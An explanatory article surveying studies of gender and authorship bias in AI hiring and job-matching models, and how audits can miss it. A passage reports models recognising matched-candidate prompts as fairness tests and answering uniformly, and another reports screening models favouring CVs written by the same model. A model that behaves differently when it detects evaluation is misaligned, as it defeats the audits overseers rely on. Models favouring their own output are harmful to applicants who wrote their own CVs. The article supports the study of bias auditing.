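In languages with grammatical gender, a job title can reveal a person's sex. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) tested five embedding models that match one job title to others. One model's top 20 matches for the Spanish "abogado" (a male lawyer) included two titles for associates or assistants. Its top 20 for "abogada" (a female lawyer) included eight for associates, assistants or interns. This was that model's most extreme Spanish example, and most rankings changed much less. The researchers did not test gender-fair forms such as "Entwickler:in", so a title that attracts women on a German job board could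 have an unknown effect on the software that decides where to show it.

### Stronger models

Current commercial models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, and their biases are different. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on matched candidates. The only 2023 model favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while later ones favoured women by up to 5.8 points or showed no gap. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that gendered language in job descriptions may help explain why audits disagree about the direction of bias. Gao and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because they gave the models each vacancy's employer, title, location and date but not its description.

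Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect.

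The researchers also asked the models what each request was for. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time when the candidates were identical apart from one detail, and 2% of the time when the candidates differed in quality. They also gave the otherwise identical candidates tied ranks in every case, even when the detail that varied was a hobby.

The experiment with 40 adverts used prompts that state a candidate's sex and almost nothing else. A stronger model might recognise such a prompt as a test and treat everyone alike, which would reveal little about how it handles a full application. The two audits give some reason to expect smaller gaps by name in current models. Neither varied the advert's wording, so they provide no evidence on whether "competitive" in an advert changes a recommendation.

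### When one model writes and another reads

Applicants also use models to write their CVs. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs. Telling the employer's model to ignore who had written the CV, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

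In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them out of ten. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most successful writing model averaged 0.45 points above the norm and the least successful 0.53 below it. When they also saw the CV, the biggest advantage fell to 0.12 points. But in the worst pairing of writing models, about two of 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues attribute the advantage largely to features such as readability and similarity to the advert.

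A word score for adverts could start to have a real effect in the same way. Suppose women do not mind "competitive", but a job board's model recommends adverts containing it to women slightly less often. Deleting the word would then show the advert to more women, and more would apply. Because a board shows each person only a few vacancies, a small change in the model's score could determine whether someone sees an advert at all. But the benefit would depend on the model. In the experiment with 40 adverts, only three of the six models individually showed a significant effect, and an employer may not know which model a job board uses or when it changes.

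Editing adverts can also make a biased model look fair. In that experiment, women scored 0.13 points below men on masculine adverts and 0.42 above them on feminine ones. If the gap changes steadily with the wording, men and women would score the same on an advert about a quarter of the way from masculine to feminine. An auditor who tested the model only on such adverts would find no gap. But the model would still be using the candidate's sex, and the gap would return if another employer's advert were worded differently.

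The same applies to CVs. On DeepSeek's figures, a woman who replaced feminine descriptions of herself with masculine ones would remove about 1.0 point of a 2.5-point salary gap. The other 1.5 points or so would remain because of her name. If she hid her name instead, the 1.0 point due to wording would remain.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi recommend counting an advert's coded words, then running the advert through the actual model with otherwise identical candidates from each group. An employer would investigate if one group's selection rate fell below 80% of the majority group's, a rule of thumb that American regulators use. The second step is much more useful than the word count because it tests the model directly. Korkmaz and colleagues similarly added a statement of gender to candidates' profiles and checked how their recommendation engine's matches changed. They ran this check on the original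 job descriptions, which matters because a test on edited ones alone could miss bias that the editing had concealed.
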